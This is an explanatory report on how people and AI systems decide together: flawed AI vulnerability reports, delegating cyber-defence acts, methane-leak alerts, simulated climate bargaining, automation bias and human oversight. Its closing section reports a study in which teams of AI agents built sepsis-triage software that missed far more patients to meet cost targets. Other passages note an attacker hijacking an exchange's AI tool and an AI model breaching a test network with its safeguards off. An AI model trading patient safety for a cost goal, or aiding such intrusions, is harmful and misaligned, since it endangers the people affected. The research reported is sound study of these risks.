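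Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, has had a similar experience. He stopped paying rewards for flaws in February 2026 because he was receiving so many invented, AI-written reports. The reports have since become much better, but they still take as much work. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he describes them as "easy to generate", hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix. Each takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to repair, so an AI system that only wrote patches faster would not save him much time.

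A Linux Foundation survey found that large open-source projects receive the most low-quality AI material and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

One remedy is to check reports before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. In the programme OpenAI introduced in *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers also review findings first. This saves maintainers work, but it gives the companies doing the checking considerable influence over which flaws get attention.

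Another remedy would be to let AI reject reports without human review. This seems reasonable for duplicates, since the original report stays open and the sender can object. It would be dangerous for flaws that only look harmless. In 2024, an AI system might well have dismissed PHP's memory problem because nobody knew how to exploit it, and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

Maintainers are a bottleneck, but more AI would not have removed every delay in the PHP case. The team lost much of the time since 2024 because it could not choose between imperfect repairs. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says that the team is moving to majority decisions. It also says its funding let several people work on the problem full time once the danger was clear. After the release, the delay came from website operators, and the maintainers had no authority over them.

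### Which acts to delegate

Attackers' AI is improving faster than most institutions can change their procedures. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

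The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed only in June, never broke in, according to the institute's blog post on the test. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would be harder.

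Faster attacks strengthen the case for delegating to AI, but it should not make every defensive decision. It helps to sort these decisions by how easily someone could undo a mistake and whose machines the mistake would affect.

| Defensive act | Whose machines | Can someone undo it? | Suitable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block suspicious traffic | The defender's own | Yes, within minutes | Delegate, with a person notified |
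| Install a patch at home | The defender's own | Usually, if there is a backup | Delegate for routine systems, adviser for hospitals and power grids |
| Take a public website offline | The defender's own | Yes, but people lose the service meanwhile | Adviser, or delegate under a rule agreed beforehand |
| Share a secret warning | None directly | No | Adviser |
| Change software on a computer abroad | Someone else's | Only if the computer still works and is reachable | Adviser |

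Blocking traffic is the decision best suited to delegation to AI. A shop may lose an hour of orders to a mistaken block, but an engineer can lift it and use the record to see what happened. The AI system's power to block still needs limits, because an attacker who knew its rules could trigger it to block a hospital's own staff. Attackers can also get in through a defender's AI tool, as when thieves hijacked one of Binance's own while stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

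Sharing a warning can be harmful, though it looks like the mildest act in the table because it changes nothing on any computer. An AI system that sent details of the PHP flaw to one wrong address in September could have done more damage than one that blocked a thousand innocent visitors. There is also less need for AI's speed here, because a secret warning typically comes weeks before a patch, which gives a person time to read the list of recipients.

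National borders matter less when a system's owner has agreed in advance to let someone else defend it. Cloudflare could protect customers' websites in many countries at once without asking any government, because those customers had chosen to route their traffic through it. In NASA's agreement with SpaceX, people similarly decide who will act, and the software acts later. A company could also authorise a foreign incident-response team to block certain traffic on its servers during an emergency, which would be an intrusion without the company's consent, even if it helped.

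### When police changed a million computers

Police have already changed software on other people's computers across borders without AI, in their operation against Emotet. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to deliver other malicious programs. The US Department of Justice counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

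In January 2021, police in several countries took control of Emotet's servers in an operation coordinated by the European agencies Europol and Eurojust. They replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers were programmed to fetch updates from the servers, so they downloaded the police file, which cut them off from the criminals. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the file uninstalled Emotet on April 25 at 1 p.m. by each computer's clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of computers at roughly one million.

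Few people would want Emotet back on their computer, and the operation is about as sympathetic a case as one could find. The police removed a criminal program rather than altering one that the owner had chosen to install. They used a single file that did the same thing everywhere, so experts could test it beforehand, and there were three months between the takeover and the removal. Even so, the owners had not agreed to it. The FBI worked with the foreign police whose file reached American computers, but some of the infected machines were probably in countries that had no part in the operation. (Whether such an act breaches another state's rights is a matter for international law.)

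An AI agent could do this kind of work much faster and on far more machines. It could write a different repair for each one, which would suit the variety of PHP servers but leave experts with no single file to test. If the repairs went wrong at 1% of the 5.1 million addresses running PHP, 51,000 would stop working properly, and their owners might not know whom to call.

OpenAI has asked the narrower question of whether governments or operators should exploit a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. That seems acceptable, because the person responsible for the machine has agreed. But OpenAI also describes a future in which constant scanning of the whole internet either alerts website owners or patches their systems. Alerts would need only a working contact address, but automatic patching would need consent from owners, and those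 who ignore updates are the least likely to give it.

### Why states hold back warnings

National teams readily share what is already public. On the night of October 20, dozens of government agencies told website operators to prepare for the PHP patches. Secret warnings are harder to share because a government that learns of a flaw before the patch comes out can use it to break into another government's ministries as well as to protect its own.

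By most accounts, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to exploit it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool, which was then used in the WannaCry attack that disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many computers did not have it.

In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners told three US government bodies and some international partners before the release. They may have had good reasons, since governments run many websites, but a government that wasn't told could reasonably wonder what the others were doing with the information. States also have secrets to protect, and a warning can reveal that a ministry is vulnerable or that an intelligence service has been reading an attacker's messages.

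A larger group is harder to trust with a secret. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, with 20 recipients. With 190, roughly one for every state, it is about 85%. OpenAI's procedure tries to limit this risk by choosing recipients according to their protective role, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret. The secrecy requirement will tend to exclude states with small or inexperienced teams, which may need the warning most.

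A sender can also share less, for example by sending a filter that blocks the attack without explaining the flaw. AI is making this less effective. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks, so projects must release patches faster. A shorter period of secrecy leaves less time for leaks, but also less time for a small country's team to prepare. The UN's cyber bodies would face the same trade-off if they had to warn every member state at once.

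## What could people and AI decide together in cutting emissions?

A warning about a methane leak is easier to share than a warning about a software flaw, because nobody can use it to break into a computer system. Since 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has sent more than 5,000 methane alerts to governments and companies, using AI for the first search. AI is already useful for measuring emissions, but only about one in eight alerts gets an answer.

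### From a satellite image to a repair

Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years but lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, so stopping a leak slows warming quickly. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) looks for very large leaks, mostly at oil and gas sites. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, describes the process in a guide, the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*:

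1. Satellites scan wide areas for raised methane levels. Others, with pixels about 30 metres across, then trace the gas to a single facility.
2. An AI model searches every new image for possible plumes.
3. At least two experts independently check each candidate against cloud cover, wind direction and earlier images of the site.
4. Analysts match the plume to a facility and its probable operator, using maps and ownership records.
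5. UNEP emails the government, usually within a week of the satellite's pass, with the location, the estimated leak rate and images. It also writes directly to companies in its oil and gas partnership.
6. The government contacts the operator, which looks for the source and reports back. UNEP keeps watching the site and publishes the data after 30 days.

The AI model flags possible methane leaks for UNEP's analysts to check, and UNEP advises governments. The analysts are needed partly because methane absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, and some minerals and structures on the ground leave a similar pattern in the images. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) found in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* that a single AI model still raised many false alarms on full-size images, and that combining several models cut these by over 74%.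 In its first eleven months of use, their system processed 25,024 images. Analysts confirmed 2,851 leaks and sent 834 notices, and a third person had to approve each notice.

According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets analysts handle 12 to 15 times more data, and it had flagged 80–85% of confirmed leaks before an expert looked. Analysts presumably found the other 15–20% some other way, so without them the system would have missed real leaks as well as sent out false alarms.

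One of the repairs was at an oil well in Algeria's Hassi Messaoud field. UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action* uses old satellite images to trace the leak back to at least 1999. The well was releasing about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year, or roughly three tonnes an hour. UNEP sent several notices during 2024, then raised the leak in person with officials and the national oil company at a training event that September. October 14 was the first time the satellites detected no plume there. They can miss leaks below about half a tonne an hour, so a small one may remain, but the large one had stopped. The timing suggests that raising the leak in person helped get it repaired after the notices alone had not.

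### Advice that nobody has to answer

By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed repairs or other fixes at 46 sites in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One leaking site can set off many alerts, so the response rate, which counts sites, is a fairer measure of the system than dividing 46 by 5,000 alerts. The rate is the share of sites UNEP sent alerts about that had a response, measured over twelve months, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). It was about 12% in 2025, and UNEP (2026) put it at 13% in June. UNEP wants 80% by 2030, a level that only ten countries have reached.

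An answer only means that someone investigated and sent information back. The Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks* reports that Mexico answered all 23 of its alerts in the year covered but had not finished a single repair. One of its offshore sites had the worst leak MARS had found. Turkmenistan answered about 20% of its 192 alerts and has stopped eight leaks. The United States answered none of its 138 alerts, and Russia, China and Iran also answered none of theirs.

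Some alerts go unanswered for administrative reasons. If a government hasn't named a contact, UNEP sends the alerts to the country's diplomatic representative and relies on them being passed to someone who can call the oil company. Nearly a third of sites get a response in countries with a named contact, compared with 2% in countries without one. The contact probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a government that plans to ignore alerts has little reason to appoint someone to receive them. Still, naming a contact takes almost no effort, and Yemen, which has one, answers nearly every alert despite years of war.

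A leak might stay open for three reasons. The first is a lack of knowledge, when the operator doesn't know about the leak. In Kazakhstan, an operator that received an alert used soap foam to find a leaking valve and quickly repaired it. The second is a lack of will, when the people responsible know about the leak and can afford the repair but don't bother. The third is a dispute over sharing costs, when everyone would gain if everyone acted but each would rather others paid.

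Large methane leaks are often cheap to repair. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in November that existing technology could eliminate 70% of methane emissions from oil and gas at low or no net cost (Xinhua, *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants*, 2026). The low response rate to leak alerts suggests that willingness to act matters a good deal even here, since most alerts would lead to repairs if ignorance were the main obstacle. Some operators, however, lack money or equipment. Yemen's national oil company replaced several leaking valves with what it had and is seeking funds for the rest.

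The United States can already find and repair methane leaks. On October 27, 2026, President Trump announced at a rally in Texas that he was ending his predecessor's methane rules, a move he said would save $45 billion. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that a satellite had found a large plume near the rally site days earlier. The European Union is preparing to delay its own methane rules on energy imports, and a better detector would not change either decision.

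Publicity about emissions can sometimes make a government more willing to act, at least if it dislikes being named as one of the worst emitters. In 2023 the Guardian used satellite data to show that Turkmenistan had the world's worst methane leaks. Sources in the country told the newspaper that this scrutiny was the "critical step" in persuading its secretive, authoritarian government to work with foreign partners.

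### Estimates that do not depend on governments

Climate negotiations rely heavily on governments' self-reporting, which has large gaps. An analysis by the research group Ember, cited in New Energy World, found that 89% of methane emissions from coal mines in 2023 went unreported to the UN climate convention because countries report so infrequently. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) adds that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their methane.

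Climate TRACE, a coalition whose founders include the former US vice-president Al Gore, estimates emissions without waiting for governments. It covers carbon dioxide and methane, and attributes emissions to individual facilities. These include more than 13,600 landfills, according to UNEP CCC's *Accelerating Methane Mitigation* (2026). For some power stations, AI models estimate how hard the plant is running from satellite images of the vapour rising from its cooling towers. The models were trained on other plants whose output is public. In October 2026 Climate TRACE published monthly figures up to August, while official national inventories tend to run about two years behind.

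MARS detects a plume and notifies a particular government after people have checked the image. Climate TRACE covers far more sources, but it infers many of its figures from activity, and no team could check every facility by hand each month. The accuracy of an estimate for a landfill in a country with little ground data depends on whether the landfill behaves like those used to train the model. MARS is therefore the better basis for telling an operator to look for a broken valve, while Climate TRACE is more useful for asking why a country's reported total is far below an outside estimate.

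Independent figures also let countries check one another's promises to cut, which is where better measurement starts to help with sharing costs.

### Teaching simulated regions to bargain

Suppose, using made-up numbers, the world consists of ten equal regions. Cutting emissions costs a region $6 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage, spread evenly across all ten, so each region gains $2 billion. A region that cuts alone loses $4 billion. If all ten cut, each pays $6 billion, gains $20 billion and ends up $14 billion ahead. But a region that lets the other nine cut gains $18 billion and pays nothing. Even when every region knows all these figures, each is still better off leaving the cuts to the others.

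Economists have long studied this problem with RICE, a model that links regional economies to the climate. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues turned it into a bargaining simulation called RICE-N for the project AI for Global Climate Cooperation. Each region is a learning agent that decides, every five simulated years, how much to invest, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to set. Cutting emissions costs money now, while warming reduces every region's output later. The agent starts out choosing more or less at random. Through reinforcement learning over many simulated centuries, it learns which choices bring its own region the most long-term benefit.

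The researchers can then add negotiation rules. In the bilateral version, one region offers to cut its emissions by at least a certain share if another region cuts its own by at least a specified share. The other region accepts or refuses. Each region's highest accepted promise becomes its minimum cut for that step.

The ten-region example shows why that last rule matters. A deal between two regions fails because each pays $6 billion and gains only $4 billion. But if one region offers the same cut to three partners at once and all of them accept, it still pays $6 billion and gains $8 billion. RICE-N can also simulate a climate club, whose members promise cuts and put tariffs on outsiders. In the example, a region always saves $4 billion by staying out, so a tariff that costs it more than that would make joining worthwhile. However, tariffs also hurt the members who impose them.

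*Artificial Intelligence in Climate Negotiations* (Badulescu, Stanomir and Ilie, 2025) summarizes a model in which regions that negotiated did better on both the climate and the economy than regions that did not cooperate. Both can improve because less warming means less economic damage. The size of the gain depends on how much damage the model assumes warming causes, which economists dispute.

A larger difficulty is that the simulation doesn't let a region break a promise it has just made, as real states can. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The simulated regions also have no elections, coal miners or parliaments that refuse to ratify a deal. RICE-N is therefore a poor forecast of what India or Brazil would do, but a reasonable way to look for loopholes in a proposed rule. If simple learning agents find a way to profit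 by joining a club and doing nothing, finance ministries probably will too. The project invited outside researchers to compete at designing better rules. This is a sensible division of labour, in which people propose the rules and decide what counts as a fair result, while the agents look for ways to exploit the rules.

### Language models at the table

Language models can exchange arguments, as diplomats do, as well as numbers, as reinforcement-learning agents do, so researchers have begun to use them as simulated negotiators. The best-known test of whether they can share a resource is a fishing simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), in which Piatti and colleagues gave five agents a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month forever.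 If the agents take much more, the stock collapses.

In tests by Piatti and colleagues, most models fished a shared lake empty, and the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs across fishing and two similar settings. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The researchers blamed much of the failure on the models' inability to work out how their choices would affect the group in the long term, which was more a lack of understanding than of goodwill. Models have become far better at reasoning since then, so the failure rate is out of date.

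The design has limits that better models don't remove. The lake recovers within a month, while the benefits of cutting emissions arrive over decades and go mostly to people who had no say in the decision. Each agent also speaks only for itself and has no cabinet to consult. In *AI Agents For Decision-Making in Climate Governance Using Policy Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper, Shan proposes a test closer to diplomacy, in which models play the parties to a negotiation over sustainability. It would score them on how persuasive their arguments are and how well they suit the context. The paper reports no results, and persuasiveness is an odd thing to reward, because a negotiator who talked a small island state into a bad deal would score well.

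A model playing Brazil also draws on what people have written about Brazil, which doesn't include the minister's private instructions. As with the simulated refugee and militia commander, agreement at a simulated summit may be due more to the models than to the deal.

### A Green Leviathan

If governments know what to do but don't do it, one response is to take the decision away from them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examines this idea in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people without a common power over them live in fear of one another, and should give up much of their freedom to a sovereign who can keep the peace.

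The climate version of the argument is that no common authority governs states, and voluntary promises have not settled who should pay for the cuts. Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline* notes that 159 countries have signed the Global Methane Pledge, which is non-binding and sets no targets for individual countries. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports no sign of a decline that year. On this argument, an AI system could measure emissions everywhere, work out the cuts required and enforce them, for instance by limiting a factory's power supply, without needing to win an election or please a donor. People should accept the loss of liberty, on this view, because nobody can be free on a planet that no longer supports them.

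Coeckelbergh takes the argument seriously but rejects its conclusion. He also rejects the libertarian reply that governments should leave people alone, because unchecked climate change would destroy freedom too. He argues that freedom includes having the conditions to live well and taking part in shaping a common world, as well as being free from interference, and that climate policy can support freedom in this sense. An AI ruler could stabilize the climate while removing people's part in deciding how to do it. But Coeckelbergh sees a role for AI in helping to bring more people, and the interests of other living things, into collective decisions.

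People who lose their homes to flooding also have little part in shaping the world, as a defender of the Leviathan could point out. That makes delay harmful, but it does not establish who should set the target. Holding warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would spare some countries great harm and cost others a great deal. How much a poor country with few past emissions owes compared with a rich one is a question of justice. An AI system can calculate the effects of each answer, but someone has to choose between them. If nobody else did, the system's builders would, and they would have a stake in the result. The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

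The plan also has a practical flaw. States would have to create the Leviathan, give it access to their power grids and agree not to switch it off. A government that won't repair a valve after UNEP tells it the location is unlikely to sign such a treaty. If enough governments were willing to sign, they could agree to binding cuts and enforce them by ordinary means. If someone imposed the system by force, the replies about liberty and legitimacy would apply in full.

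### Letting a measurement trigger a rule

Governments can attach legal consequences to emissions measurements and still choose their own targets. The IEA's guide to methane alerts is non-binding, but it advises countries to give officials clear legal authority to make operators respond. A parliament could pass a law that applies when AI detects a plume of more than five tonnes an hour (the top quarter of events) and UNEP's analysts confirm it. The operator might then have ten days to find the source and report back, or pay a fine, and could appeal to a court if it disagreed.

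The European Union's carbon market already has a rule of this general kind, though it doesn't need AI. Since 2019, the market's reserve has held back some pollution permits from auction whenever too many unused ones are in circulation. Like a fixed threshold for when satellites dodge, the rule is debated in advance and then applied without a new political decision each time.

A government needs political will only once, when it passes such a law, instead of every time an alert arrives. The law can also help countries share costs if several adopt the same rule and can see from independent data that the others are applying it. But it cannot bind a government that changes its mind. For example, a 2024 American rule let approved outside groups report very large leaks to the regulator and required operators to investigate them. Colman and colleagues report that the regulator is now poised to eliminate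 the penalties.

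## Do people and AI systems decide better together than apart?

UNEP has analysts confirm methane plumes that AI has flagged. Like most joint arrangements, this relies on people improving the result. Experiments show that, on average, people decide better with AI than without it, but people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

### When the AI is the stronger partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how they did together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

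The losses came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, where pairs were 0.27 behind the better partner. When people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs were 0.19 ahead. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between choosing and creating probably isn't.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair trailed it by 0.54. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people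 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Comparing a human-AI team with whichever partner decides better alone sets a demanding standard, because an institution may not know beforehand which partner that is, and the law may forbid leaving the decision to AI.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but also overturns 80 of its right answers. Together they are right in 900 + 60 − 80 = 880 cases, 20 fewer than the AI alone.

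Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its right answers, the condition is:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a human reviewer improves on its accuracy only if *c*, the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, is more than nine times *w*, the share of its right answers the reviewer overturns. Here *c* is 60% and *w* is about 8.9%, so the ratio is only 6.75. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. In 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would correct 6 of that AI's 10 errors but overturn 88 of its 990 right answers, so the pair would get 908 right, compared with 990 for the AI alone. A reviewer who doesn't improve along with the AI therefore does more damage as the AI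 gets better.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. An unnecessary satellite manoeuvre wastes fuel, while failing to predict a collision can result in the loss of two satellites. If each corrected error mattered ten times as much as each overturned right answer, the 60 corrections would outweigh the 80 new mistakes. An institution can also have people review only some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, to let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors.

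### What newer models change

Most of the systems in the 2024 review predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. They did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

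*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The doctors' main problem was ignoring good advice. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, and changed only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion.

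In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. As in the 1,000-case problem, the physicians ended up right in some of the cases that the AI got wrong (31 of the 92), but wrong in some that it got right (67 of the 644).

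Other experiments have found gains from working together. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. In a separate dataset, where people received AI advice but could not reply, pairs did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differed. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI, so an institution's most knowledgeable expert may not be its best reviewer.

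*AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* reports another gain. In a question-answering contest, teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% of answers right. Choosing the best AI on each team for every question would have given about 75%.

The order of work can also matter. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an AI system compared its own diagnosis with a doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's view first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, but the difference could be due to chance. When the system was given the doctor's answer first, its analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to move towards that answer. A committee that wants two independent opinions should therefore collect the AI's before showing it anyone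 else's.

### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence gives reason to doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

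The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to abandon a right answer 38 times, or about 7%, and to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Evidence that looks convincing can make people less careful. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes started with the right answer when the AI was wrong. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. A diplomat who reads an AI summary with a plausible reference to a treaty article might make the same mistake.

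The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. Many such studies use paid online workers who have little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found weaker or no automation bias among experts doing tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise does not reliably prevent this bias.

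People can also be selective about which advice they follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked people to judge teachers with the help of predictions from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no general automation bias. But people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this pattern in a further experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, conducted after a scandal over childcare benefits.

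### Do oversight rules work?

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that most people can't provide the oversight they require. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

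Green also objects that these rules make bad algorithms look safe. A government can adopt a faulty system, point to the official who checks it, and let that official take the blame, fairly or not. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that child welfare experts have corrected wrong advice from algorithms, and Green acknowledges a similar case in Pennsylvania. The useful question is therefore what people need in order to oversee these systems effectively.

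Training is one possible remedy, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a more encouraging trial, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with AI's help, compared with 42.6% for those without its help. Those figures don't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, which seems more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

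Overseers also need time. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* gives the example of a hiring system whose faults go unnoticed because there are too many applicants to check in the time available. An institution can work out beforehand how many reviewers it needs, as in the earlier estimate for Starlink's manoeuvres.

Operators also need the power to refuse a system's output. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says it is a common mistake to assume that they have the authority to decide and proper means to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not hurt a person's career, as it would if managers judged staff by how many cases they cleared.

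An institution can test whether these conditions are enough. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements (2025)* suggests observing overseers for a set period to see whether they detect errors and override them correctly. During an exercise, a satellite operator could mix 50 bad recommendations and 450 good ones into its engineers' queue. Counting how many of each the engineers change would give both rates in the 1,000-case formula.

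### Can AI help a group agree?

Groups that govern together often have to write a text that everyone can accept, which is closer to creating than to choosing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator for this task and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

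1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. The AI drafts a statement for the whole group.
3. The members criticise the draft.
4. The AI revises it.

Tessler and colleagues trained an AI system to write statements that a group would approve of. They tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate change. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, rating them clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people simply shared their opinions. The AI's statements gave dissenting views a prominent place rather than just siding with the majority.

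A group can strongly approve of a statement that is false or too vague to act on. It could, for example, endorse a climate plan that would not cut emissions. The participants also had no power to carry out what they agreed on and did not have to answer to a government. Tessler and colleagues warn that the method needs participants who represent the wider population and take part in good faith. Negotiators who misstate their positions do not meet the second condition.

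Later commentators have asked what a group loses when it deliberates through a machine. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the experiment but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Delegates who argue over a draft learn whom they can trust, and they may need that knowledge when the agreement runs into trouble. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that little empirical research has examined whether such tools are effective.

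### When AI agents work in teams

If every delegation or satellite operator uses its own AI agent, the agents will also have to work with one another. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that agents that perform well individually do not necessarily work well as a team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

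Teams of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed safety more often than agents working alone. Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, missed about 17 more of 28 sepsis patients than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or of a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

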